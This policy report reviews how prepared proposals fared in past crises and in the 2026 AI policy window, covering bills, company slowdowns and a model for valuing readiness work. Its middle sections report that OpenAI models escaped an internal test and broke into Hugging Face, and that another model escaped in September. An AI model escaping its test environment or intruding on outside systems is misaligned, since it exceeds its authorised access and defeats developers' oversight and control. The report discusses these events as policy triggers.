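Preparing for more events helps only if the events are different enough. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 disasters in a set of American planning scenarios involved terrorism. They would rather governments ask which abilities, such as restricting access to computing power, would help in many different emergencies. Their trial is too small to settle which abilities those are, since it covers only 13 of 65 and gives each at most two ratings.

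The Maginot Line is a famous example of preparing for the wrong event. Leicht uses it to warn that a misleading first shock could commit AI policy to the wrong problem, and describes the line as a French response to German aggression in the early 1930s that proved useless in 1940. But the French parliament approved the funding in January 1930, three years before Hitler took power. The forts also did much of what their planners intended, which was to protect the border with Germany and force an attacker to go through Belgium, where France's best mobile troops would meet him. The Germans did attack through Belgium, but their main armoured force came through the Ardennes forest, which French commanders considered too difficult for a rapid advance and had defended thinly.

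France's prepared defence held, but France lost because its commanders were wrong about the places the defence didn't cover. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if inspectors watched every large data centre perfectly while developers learned to train dangerous models in small ones.

### When disasters led to treaties

In a review for The Option Space, Ben Norman compares the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the discovery of the ozone hole, and COVID-19, and finds that a warning shot is more likely to lead to an international agreement when five conditions already hold. The table applies these conditions to AI and to the three events that led to treaties. On AI, Norman concentrates on institutions, causes and politics, so the other two entries for AI are this report's interpretation of the evidence in earlier sections.

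| Condition | Chernobyl | Ozone hole | COVID-19 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable institution | The International Atomic Energy Agency, with the Soviet Union already a member | The UN Environment Programme | The World Health Organization, which could not enforce its rules | No body has both the expertise and the diplomatic standing |
| Clear cause | Radioactive traces led to one reactor | Scientists tied the damage to a group of industrial chemicals | Governments still dispute the origin | Hard to tell a model's own behaviour from misuse or careless deployment |
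| Harm across borders | Fallout over much of Europe | More ultraviolet light, and so more skin cancer, in many countries | Worldwide | Depends on the event |
| Political alignment | Foreign pressure, and a new openness in Moscow | The Reagan administration and the chemical company DuPont came to support a treaty | Rivalry over vaccines and blame | The major powers compete and have barely begun to agree on what AI safety means |
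| Available solution | Agency staff who could draft treaties quickly | Substitute chemicals and a workable treaty design | Existing health regulations | Drafts and prototypes, mostly unfinished |

After Chernobyl, governments agreed two binding conventions within five months, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping them deal with it. The ozone treaty followed two years after scientists reported the hole, but scientists had first warned of the danger in 1974, and industry had lobbied successfully against regulation for about ten years. The agreement after COVID-19 took more than three years to negotiate. It has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States is not a party.

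The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island produced no treaty. Hardly any radiation escaped, and Americans could fix the problems by changing their own rules. But the American nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect its members' plants and compare their performance, and after Chernobyl it became the model for a worldwide association, although nobody had designed it for that purpose. A safety practice that works in one country may therefore be better preparation for an international crisis than a draft treaty, because other countries can see it working.

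Chatham House reaches similar conclusions from a partly different set of crises. It finds that crises speed up existing procedures but rarely create new ones. One of its examples is WannaCry, malicious software that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day in 2017 and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain had recently opened a national cybersecurity centre, which coordinated much of the response, and the government later reformed how it handled such attacks. Very little changed internationally, where no institution had the authority to act.

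On this view, what AI governance most lacks is institutions. The seismologists who prepared to monitor a nuclear test ban had an official group in Geneva long before there was a treaty. Anyone drafting an AI agreement today also has to ask which organisation would convene the negotiations.

### Insiders and outsiders

In the four cases where proposals were adopted, most of the prepared work came from people already in government: Treasury staff, the Justice Department and senators, a commission created by Congress, and national delegations to a treaty. gabsherm acknowledges this about the American cases. None of the main texts came from an independent nonprofit.

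Swagel's account of 2008 describes what happened to outsiders' ideas. In March of that year the economist Martin Feldstein published a plan to offer every homeowner a government loan that would replace part of the mortgage. Treasury staff considered it seriously, even checking how well the tax authorities collected similar debts, but dropped it because the spending had no political support. Swagel suggested that other academics, who wanted to turn banks' debts into shares, "spend more time in Washington", because their idea would have required an immediate change to bankruptcy law.

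Outsiders did better when they helped officials with something those officials already wanted. University auction specialists designed a way to price mortgage assets, although Paulson cancelled the purchases in November before anyone used it. Economists who had publicly called for the government to buy stakes in banks made it easier for Paulson to change course. The Treasury was hearing the idea for the bank debt guarantee from Wall Street economists.

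Insiders do not always draft well. Paulson's staff wrote the clause that would have barred court review, and Swagel later called the three-page bill's brevity a communications mistake. Congressional staff then insisted on a rule against "unjust enrichment", under which the Treasury could not pay more for a security than the seller had paid. The rule effectively stopped investors from buying bad assets from banks and reselling them to the government, although such sales would have helped get those assets off the banks' books. Treasury staff pointed this out, but the rule still became law. An outside group with no hope of getting its own bill adopted might still help by spotting such mistakes in time and knowing whom to call.

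### Why the cases give no success rate

Writers remember these examples because someone adopted the proposals. The real numbers are unknown, but suppose that 1,000 proposals for fighting terrorism existed in 2001 and Congress used 30 of them. A history of those 30 would make preparation look reliable, even though 97% of the proposals went unused. A report with more than 80 recommendations is also likely to resemble some later law, whether or not it led to that law.

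Even the success stories include some failures. Lieberman's amendment failed in 1995, despite a terrorist attack the month before. The hate crimes bill failed in 2001, and neither Feldstein's loans nor the Treasury's own auctions went ahead in 2008.

Norman's review is better balanced, because it includes an accident that produced no treaty and mentions other events that produced little, such as the 2014 Ebola outbreak. But four main cases are too few to show which of five conditions matter most, particularly when the conditions overlap. Norman also chose well-documented cases that people in AI governance often discuss, and describes the review as a rough map rather than a predictive model.

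AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) covers more events, from oil spills to medical scandals, and records how relevant each was to the policy activists wanted. Mad cow disease, for example, had little to do with genetically modified crops, yet it was among the events that preceded a sharp rise in European opposition to them and a lasting near-ban. The possibility that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, whose relevance AI Impacts rates as unclear, prompted some efforts to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous but no significant change in policy. This list is selective too, since it consists mainly of events that activists managed to use.

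Studies that start from disasters rather than laws, such as those DeLeo and colleagues reviewed, are less encouraging. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, including many that led to little change. Earthquakes, which had an organised community of scientists and engineers, led to more discussion of prevention than hurricanes, after which Congress mostly discussed relief. This gives some support to building up a body of experts in advance. But Birkland mainly measured attention, such as news coverage and testimony to Congress, rather than what happened to particular proposals.

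A direct test would list every serious proposal in circulation the day before a crisis and follow each one for several years. For 2008, researchers would have to trace Feldstein's loan plan as carefully as the Treasury's memo.

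## What happened to prepared proposals in the AI policy windows of 2023 and 2026

Nobody listed the AI proposals in circulation before the 2023 and 2026 policy windows, so that direct test isn't possible here either. But most of the texts have dates, and some of the people behind them have explained where they came from. Many proposals attract attention or endorsements but go no further, so it also matters whether anyone introduced them in a legislature, enacted them or put them into practice.

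### What lasted from 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and heads of government soon began discussing AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Elon Musk and thousands of others signed it, but no leading company agreed to the pause.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, noted that such calls were not tied to tests for dangerous capabilities. It proposed that developers pause together when those tests found such capabilities. In a survey the paper cites, 93% of 51 experts thought a lab should pause if it detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Companies adopted the testing and wrote individual if-then commitments, but they did not adopt the joint pause.

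The US government also took up testing. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the largest models share safety test results. The Trump administration rescinded the order, as Kahn and Forlini recount in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). The Biden administration's testing institute survived under a new name, CAISI. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorised it, so another administration could close it.

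State laws took longer to pass but have lasted better so far. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill co-sponsored by the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, but the governor vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. Biden's order was cancelled, but the main House bill of 2026 uses the same threshold, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

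### The Hugging Face break-in and its consequences

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an internal test and broken into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion and contacted law enforcement before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it.

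Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded to the disclosure almost immediately, calling for mandatory testing, disclosure of incidents and international cooperation. Two days after the disclosure, House members introduced two bills on advanced AI. Five days after that, AI company employees published a letter asking the government for ways to slow development.

By the time of the break-in, officials had been worried about AI and cyberattacks since Anthropic announced Mythos in April. In early June, President Trump signed an order inviting companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out a mandatory licence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor whom Kahn and Forlini interviewed, doubted that the break-in alone would lead to regulation but thought it might as one of several "wake-up moments". His view fits the finding that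 windows tend to open after a series of events.

People also drew different lessons from the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive wanted fewer restrictions on models, because American models had refused to help analyse the attack and the company had to use a Chinese one. A researcher at Georgetown University concluded that the United States should support open models, while Robert Trager at Oxford expected governments to restrict them. A security executive wanted stronger controls outside the model, and the head of an identity company wanted better online credentials. Most of these lessons are reasonable, but none requires slowing AI development.

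### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* is a letter of a few sentences, published on 28 July. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. A copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) has 1,134 names from the first day, 267 of them anonymous, and the total passed 1,200 the next day. Signatories include Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies also endorsed the letter.

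The letter's wording seems to be new, but the idea is older. In June, Quartz reported on a post in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and a colleague argued that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Anthropic mentioned that work when it endorsed the letter. MIRI's 2025 off-switch proposal is a more detailed version of the idea, though no public document connects it with the letter. It isn't publicly known who wrote the letter's first draft.

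In effect, the signatories were asking the government to do readiness work. This let people sign whether they thought a slowdown was urgent or merely possible. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considers that the letter's great strength. Nate Soares of MIRI called it "softpedaling". He argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed about whether it would collapse as much as they disagree about AI. thezvi agreed that the letter understates the danger but thought a blunter one would have lost signatures.

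Both seem right, but the vagueness had another drawback. The letter names no agency, budget or first step, so an official who agreed with every word would still have to work out what to do. MIRI had already published a list of possible first steps, such as chip tracking and a hotline, but the letter includes none of them.

### The bills in Congress

The bill with the clearest history is the FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They had released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June, nearly seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites analysts at the law firm DLA Piper who think the draft's rules for developers draw on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. So ideas that failed in California in 2024 may have reached Congress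 through milder state laws.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A new under secretary would license independent organisations to assess the companies. Two days isn't long enough to write and negotiate such a bill, so the June draft must have helped. But the sponsors already planned to turn that draft into a bill, so the break-in may not have prompted them to introduce it.

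The AI Kill Switch Act, from Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, appeared on the same day. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the largest AI systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for companies that disobeyed. The origin of its text is unknown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises a problem with its definitions. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face break-in began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not apply to the event that prompted it. Such a mistake is easy to make when a bill follows an event by two days, and the sponsors could fix it with a few words.

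Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar announced a much stronger bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23–24 September. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Companies that broke the ban could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution, and individuals could get up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Read literally, this definition might cover some models already on sale.

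The announcement doesn't identify who drafted the bill. An October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute likely influenced it. The statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence and, according to the Center for AI Safety, gathered more than 50,000 signatures. But it would let the ban end once there was scientific consensus and public support, while the bill's ban is permanent. The bill also shares MIRI's aim of an international agreement, but its summary doesn't include any of MIRI's limits on training.

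The bill's supporters cited the companies' if-then commitments directly. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Senator Bernie Sanders, quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause under certain conditions, and argues that the bill would hold the companies to their word. Anthropic had dropped its quoted 2023 promise seven months before the announcement, but a promise that a company has abandoned can still help a legislator make a case.

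Senate Majority Leader John Thune, fellow Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a narrower bill. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. The government could also block some models, subject to challenge in court, and states would lose the power to enforce some of their own AI laws. These details came from aides and lobbyists. The senators had published no text, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), so the bill's origin cannot be traced.

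Congress had little time left for the talks before the November elections. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to concentrate on child safety, and the House had only one working week between mid-September and the elections. Everett and Gold report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September.

The elections then gave Democrats new majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte. The new version would let states keep stronger laws and would make companies disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. The July bill would have barred states from adding many requirements.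 The prepared draft is still in use, but its contents depend heavily on who controls Congress.

Democrats still need Republican votes to pass an AI bill. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin explains that a bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a veto. From January, Democrats would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a Trump veto. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get past a filibuster, but that one able to survive a veto might be too weak to do much good. Wiblin expects more from popular measures and from bills that Congress has to pass.

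Limits on chip exports may be the first of these to succeed. In November, a scandal over suspected Chinese intelligence links to the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, strengthened a push to include them in the annual defence bill. Legislators already had several chip bills to draw on, and House leaders of both parties supported the idea. Nvidia also announced that it would require some foreign cloud providers to verify where its chips are. People who prepared chip tracking for an AI treaty may therefore see part of it adopted because of fears about China, after a scandal unrelated to humans losing control of AI.

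### OpenAI and the state legislators

On 9 September, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Congress in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. Lehane said the proposals came from OpenAI's earlier *Blueprint for Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A week later, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action before the elections was essentially gone.

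OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to support. Lehane attributes the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities. This is evidence that events can change a company's position, but OpenAI endorsed the bills only after the legislature had passed all four, when its support could help only with the governor's decision.

One of them, SB 813, would set up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks. The idea has an unusually long history outside government. In 2019 Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private bodies to regulate AI, and a nonprofit called Fathom has promoted the California bill since 2025. The bill started moving without a break-in or a crisis to prompt it. The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors are a similar idea, though nobody has documented a connection.

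The sponsors of the three existing state laws instead asked AI companies to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called recent incidents a "warning shot to us all". The request resembles the joint pause proposed in 2023, but the phrase "pace the frontier" suggests that the July letter influenced it more. It has no legal force. The sponsors, five of the legislators who have done most to regulate AI, explain that the technology is likely to advance faster than governments can act.

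### Anthropic's bill and Amodei's essays

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* summarises its three stages: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually some coordination with China. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support. Two days later Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

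In October, Politico revealed that Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill. Under the draft, the government could block a model only with a judge's approval, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill would also override some state laws. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* points out that in June Anthropic had wanted states to keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law.

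Anthropic's draft bill has the best-documented origin of the 2026 texts. A spokesperson quoted in Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) traced it to the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic had promoted since June. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, called the bill a "translation" of that framework into legislative language. In remarks reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he added that the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new to include.

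Anthropic had draft legislation ready when Congress wanted it, but the draft was already out of date. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in some key ways. He argued that new bills should go further because political momentum had moved towards safety since July. Anthropic's draft suggests that a modest text written before a crisis can set expectations too low once the crisis has made more possible, although people doing readiness work usually worry about asking for too much.

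Amodei's second essay went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, sets out principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists five main elements:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models
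- outside evaluators inside companies, with access like an employee's
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop a more advanced one
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further

Anthropic already runs a 14-day version of the waiting period, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. No bill accompanied the essay, so someone still has to define a "powerful" model and decide when the 60 days begin.

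### Where the proposals stood in early December

The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could be included in a final law. Congress had enacted none of the proposals below.

| Proposal | Where it came from | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | New wording for an older idea; drafters unknown | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
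| FRONTIER Act | The sponsors' June draft, which probably borrowed from state laws | Introduced; sponsor rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Unknown | Introduced; in committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Unknown; its sponsors cite company promises | Introduced |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Unknown; no public text when talks stalled | No agreement before the election |
| OpenAI's request to Congress | OpenAI's earlier *Blueprint* | A public request, with no bill attached |
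| State sponsors' pacing framework | New, but echoes the July letter | A request to companies |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Anthropic's June framework | Circulated to a few congressional offices |
| Amodei's principles | The September essay and Anthropic's own practice | Published as an essay |
| Chip export limits | Several existing bills | Under discussion for the annual defence bill |

The White House did reach one agreement with the companies, an accord that Trump signed in September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The Associated Press reports that it is voluntary and mainly covers measures such as safety audits, so it is much weaker than the international effort the employees had requested.

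### The voluntary slowdowns

Companies changed their practices sooner than governments did. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said in late July that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause some training. The August slowdown over Astra followed, and OpenAI paused training again after another model escaped in September.

Amodei said that Anthropic delayed its next model to improve the model's security and alignment. The delay of at least six weeks would just about qualify as Plan C, except that Anthropic kept working on other things.

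These slowdowns are the clearest examples in 2026 of companies carrying out safety measures, and they weaken the claim that no company can slow down alone. But each was short, and the company chose when it began and ended. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much progress the companies gave up, since a six-week delay sets a company back less if its researchers spend the time improving methods for the next training run.

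Prepared work helped in August, when OpenAI acted on the threshold in its own framework. Neither company has attributed its slowdown to a plan from an outside group. Outside groups may still have influenced them indirectly, since several employees involved had worked on AI safety for years.

### Too weak, too strong or self-serving

Critics who want a halt think Amodei's proposals would let the dangerous part of AI development continue. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, considers the waiting periods too short. Without counting training time, even a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow roughly four to six rounds of self-improvement a year, and the 14-day version would allow up to 26.

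Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models one at a time, since nobody can reliably measure how dangerous a model might become. They warn that companies could continue much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". This is a strong objection to Amodei's testing and thresholds, but a weaker one to the waiting period, which would apply whatever the tests found.

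Amodei rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because AI has great benefits. thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents the five elements as a minimum. Lehane makes a more practical case for accepting imperfect bills, since waiting for a better one may mean getting nothing. That is reasonable when a weak law can be strengthened later, but much less so when the law stops states from passing stronger ones, as Anthropic's draft would have done in some areas.

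Opponents of regulation think even these proposals go too far. Trump suggested that strong rules would drive the companies into bankruptcy, and the state-run *Global Times* in China accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech lobby, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, though Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the association's own assumptions. Thune, a Republican, has argued that Congress can guard against catastrophic risks without harming America's position in the AI race.

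Critics on both sides of the debate have raised the charge of self-interest. David Sacks, a former Trump adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that only large companies could follow. A company leading the race also has an obvious reason to favor slowing it, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was in the lead and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slowdown.

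A weakness in Sacks' version of the charge is that most of these bills exempt small companies. The June draft, for example, put its main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. A better version is that a large company might support a weak federal law to escape strong state ones. thezvi suspected this in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino replied that the company would revise the clause on state laws, and Amodei has since promised to seek a federal law that leaves states largely free to go further.

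Bullock doubts that promise and suggests testing it by writing the strong bill described in Amodei's essay and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. This would be a good job for a group that does readiness work. The drafting requires a few months, and either answer would be useful.

### Which links held

The break-in was alarming, but it left time to respond. Officials and companies repeatedly cited it as a reason for new rules, and attention lasted for months, which was a better outcome than pessimists expected. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But many of those voters were probably thinking about electricity bills, and people who are concerned about data centres don't necessarily support a pause.

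There was usable work on audits, incident reports and export controls, but little on slowing AI development across companies and countries, which is why more than 1,200 employees signed a letter asking the government to help create it. MIRI's agreement and Plan A were public before the letter, but no government has taken up either, and no bill's sponsors have credited them.

Trust played much the same role as in other fields' crises. The FRONTIER Act's text came from two legislators who had already negotiated it with each other, and OpenAI's rules came from the company itself. Outside groups did best when they worked through a sympathetic legislator for years before the crisis, as they did in California. Nonprofits may have helped more with the federal bills than the public record shows, because congressional offices rarely name the people who send them proposed text.

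Prepared proposals became outdated sooner than most drafters would have expected. Anthropic's framework looked timid after four months, and Trahan had to rewrite a July bill in November. In both cases, the politics changed before the technology made the text obsolete. Nobody can yet say whether prepared proposals did better than improvised ones, because Congress has not passed a law to compare.

One episode can't settle how often readiness work succeeds. Suppose someone considers two theories equally likely, one that a prepared proposal becomes law in 33% of windows and the other that it does so in only 5%. If the 2026 window closed without a law, that result would have a probability of 67% under the first theory and 95% under the second, so the person should lower their probability for the first theory only from 50% to about 41%. The window is also still open, since a new Congress takes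 office in January and will already have several of these texts.

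## How to judge readiness work before a window opens

A draft treaty that no government has used may be excellent work that hasn't yet had a policy window, or it may be worthless. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because in both cases the draft sits on a website, gets some praise, and has no results, which its drafters can explain by saying that no window has opened. The next window might show whether the draft is useful, but a funder has to decide this year whether to pay for another year of drafting.

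A rough calculation can show where a project is weakest, and people can test parts of it before a crisis. They should be modest about the results, because the best-studied attempt to score preparedness in advance, which was for pandemics, has a mixed record.

### A simple value model

The chain from draft to use gave a formula for a single window. To compare projects, it helps to add what they cost and what they would be worth if no window ever came. This version is only an illustration:

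V = w × f × u × r × d + n − c

V is the project's net value. The other letters mean:

- w: the chance that a window opens in time
- f: the chance that the work fits the event that opened it
- u: the chance that an adopter uses it
- r: the share of the work that is still valid by then
- d: how much better the result is than what the adopter would have improvised
- n: what the work is worth if no window comes, already multiplied by the chance of that
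- c: the cost

V, d, n and c need a common unit, such as dollars. Nobody can put a convincing dollar figure on a slightly better response to a catastrophe, so the formula is more useful for comparing two projects than for estimating the value of one.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a funder can pay for either a draft treaty or a prototype device that monitors data centres, and n and c are the same for both.

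| Project | w | f | u | r | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty draft | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0096 |
| Verification prototype | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.036 |

The treaty would be useful in fewer crises than the prototype, since most crises won't make governments want a treaty. But it would stay usable longer, because most of its articles would still apply even if its numerical limits went out of date, while engineers might have to rebuild half the prototype for new machines.

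The treaty draft is worth 0.0096d and the monitoring prototype 0.036d, so the draft would need to produce 3.75 times the gain to match the prototype. Betting on that may be reasonable, because a treaty that ended a dangerous race could do far more good than a better monitoring device. But if rivals won't sign without verification, much of the treaty's value depends on somebody funding the prototype too.

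The hardest number to guess, w, doesn't affect this comparison because both projects depend on the same window. A funder needs w only to decide whether to support readiness work at all, rather than, say, a campaign for a bill already before Congress.

Raising the draft's chance of uptake from 0.1 to 0.2 would double its value, while keeping every article perfectly up to date would increase its value by only a quarter.

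As in the earlier formula, each probability is conditional on the steps before it, so u is the probability that the officials in office after the event would adopt the proposal. Those officials may be frightened or newly elected, and u can be much higher than the chance that today's officials would adopt it.

Another easy mistake is to estimate a draft's value by multiplying its average chance of uptake by the average share that will still be valid. Suppose the window is equally likely to come early or late. If it comes early, 90% of the draft is still valid, but the chance of uptake is only 10%. If it comes late, officials are more worried and the chance of uptake is 50%, but only 10% of the draft is still valid. The averages are 30% for uptake and 50% for validity, which multiply to 0.15. But the early case gives 0.09 and the late case 0.05, so the true average is 0.07. The draft is worth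 less than half of what the averages suggest because it is most out of date when officials are most likely to use it.

Durability matters more when several windows may open before the work is obsolete. Suppose three windows are certain to come and an adopter uses the work at most once. At the three windows, 80%, 64% and 51% of the draft is still valid, compared with 50%, 25% and 12.5% of the prototype. The draft is then worth about 0.057d and the prototype 0.142d, so the prototype is worth about 2.5 times as much as the draft, down from 3.75 times with a single window. This calculation treats the windows as independent, which overstates the chance of adoption at later windows, because officials who turned a draft down because they didn't trust the people who wrote it will probably do so again.

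All the inputs are guesses, and small errors multiply. If each of the draft's four numbers could be half or double the guess, with r capped at 1, their product could be anywhere from 0.0006 to 0.096, a 160-fold range. It makes more sense to ask which guess would have to change, and by how much, to reverse the decision. With equal gains, the draft catches up if its chance of uptake is 37.5% instead of 10%, so the funder should find out whether any official wants it.

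The gain d can also be negative. A weak draft that reaches a panicked legislature first may displace a stronger law that its staff would have written. In that case, a higher chance of uptake increases the expected harm.

### Planning for many crises at once

The chance of fit, f, is hard to guess because nobody knows which crisis will come. Mengesha and colleagues propose counting instead. Their August 2026 paper adapts capability-based planning, a defence method in which planners work out what abilities they would need across many possible wars rather than preparing for the most likely one. Britain's influenza plan shows what can go wrong with the usual approach of preparing for the most likely crisis.

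They define a capability as something a government can do to a particular target, such as cutting off an AI model that is already in public use. They list 65 capabilities and check them against varied scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks.

Within each class, three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations of answers. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether somebody intends the harm, whether only a few actors have the AI, and whether the AI acts without human approval. For loss of control, they are whether only a few actors have the AI, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. The planners look for a scenario for each combination, even an unlikely one, and choose the most severe if several fit. This should keep them from repeatedly writing about the same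 crisis they already worry about.

For each pair of capability and scenario, raters go through three yes-or-no gates:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it, because there is no realistic substitute?

They then score effectiveness and externalities (side effects) from 1 to 3. Effectiveness ranges from making no difference to changing the course of the crisis. Externalities range from money and effort spent to harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original danger.

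The deployable gate is closely related to d in the value model. Preparing a capability in advance gains little if officials could improvise it in time.

A government can then rank capabilities by whatever rule suits it. Two of the rules are:

no-regret score = number of scenarios in which the capability is applicable, effectiveness is at least 2 and externalities are at most 2

insurance score = number of scenarios in which the capability is necessary, effectiveness is at least 2 and the scenario is at least a global catastrophe

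Suppose planners use 28 scenarios to compare a register of AI chips with an emergency power to shut down data centres. The register helps with tolerable side effects in 18 scenarios, but is indispensable in only two catastrophic ones. The shutdown power helps in nine, with severe side effects in six of them, and is indispensable in seven catastrophic ones. The no-regret rule counts the scenarios where a measure helps with tolerable side effects, so it favours the register by 18 to 3. The insurance rule counts the catastrophic scenarios where a measure is indispensable, so it favours the shutdown power by 7 to 2. Planners can use this method to see which measure each rule favours, but not to decide which rule a government should prefer.

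In the paper's pilot, mobilising institutions and organising joint international action ranked near the top under almost every rule. The main exception was a rule that counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions was useful in nearly every scenario but met that standard in just 4% of them, compared with 32% for cutting off models already in use.

The raters thought a government would have to prepare all but one of the capabilities beforehand. The gap between what the scenarios required and what officials could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological attacks (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), where existing agencies could do some of the work.

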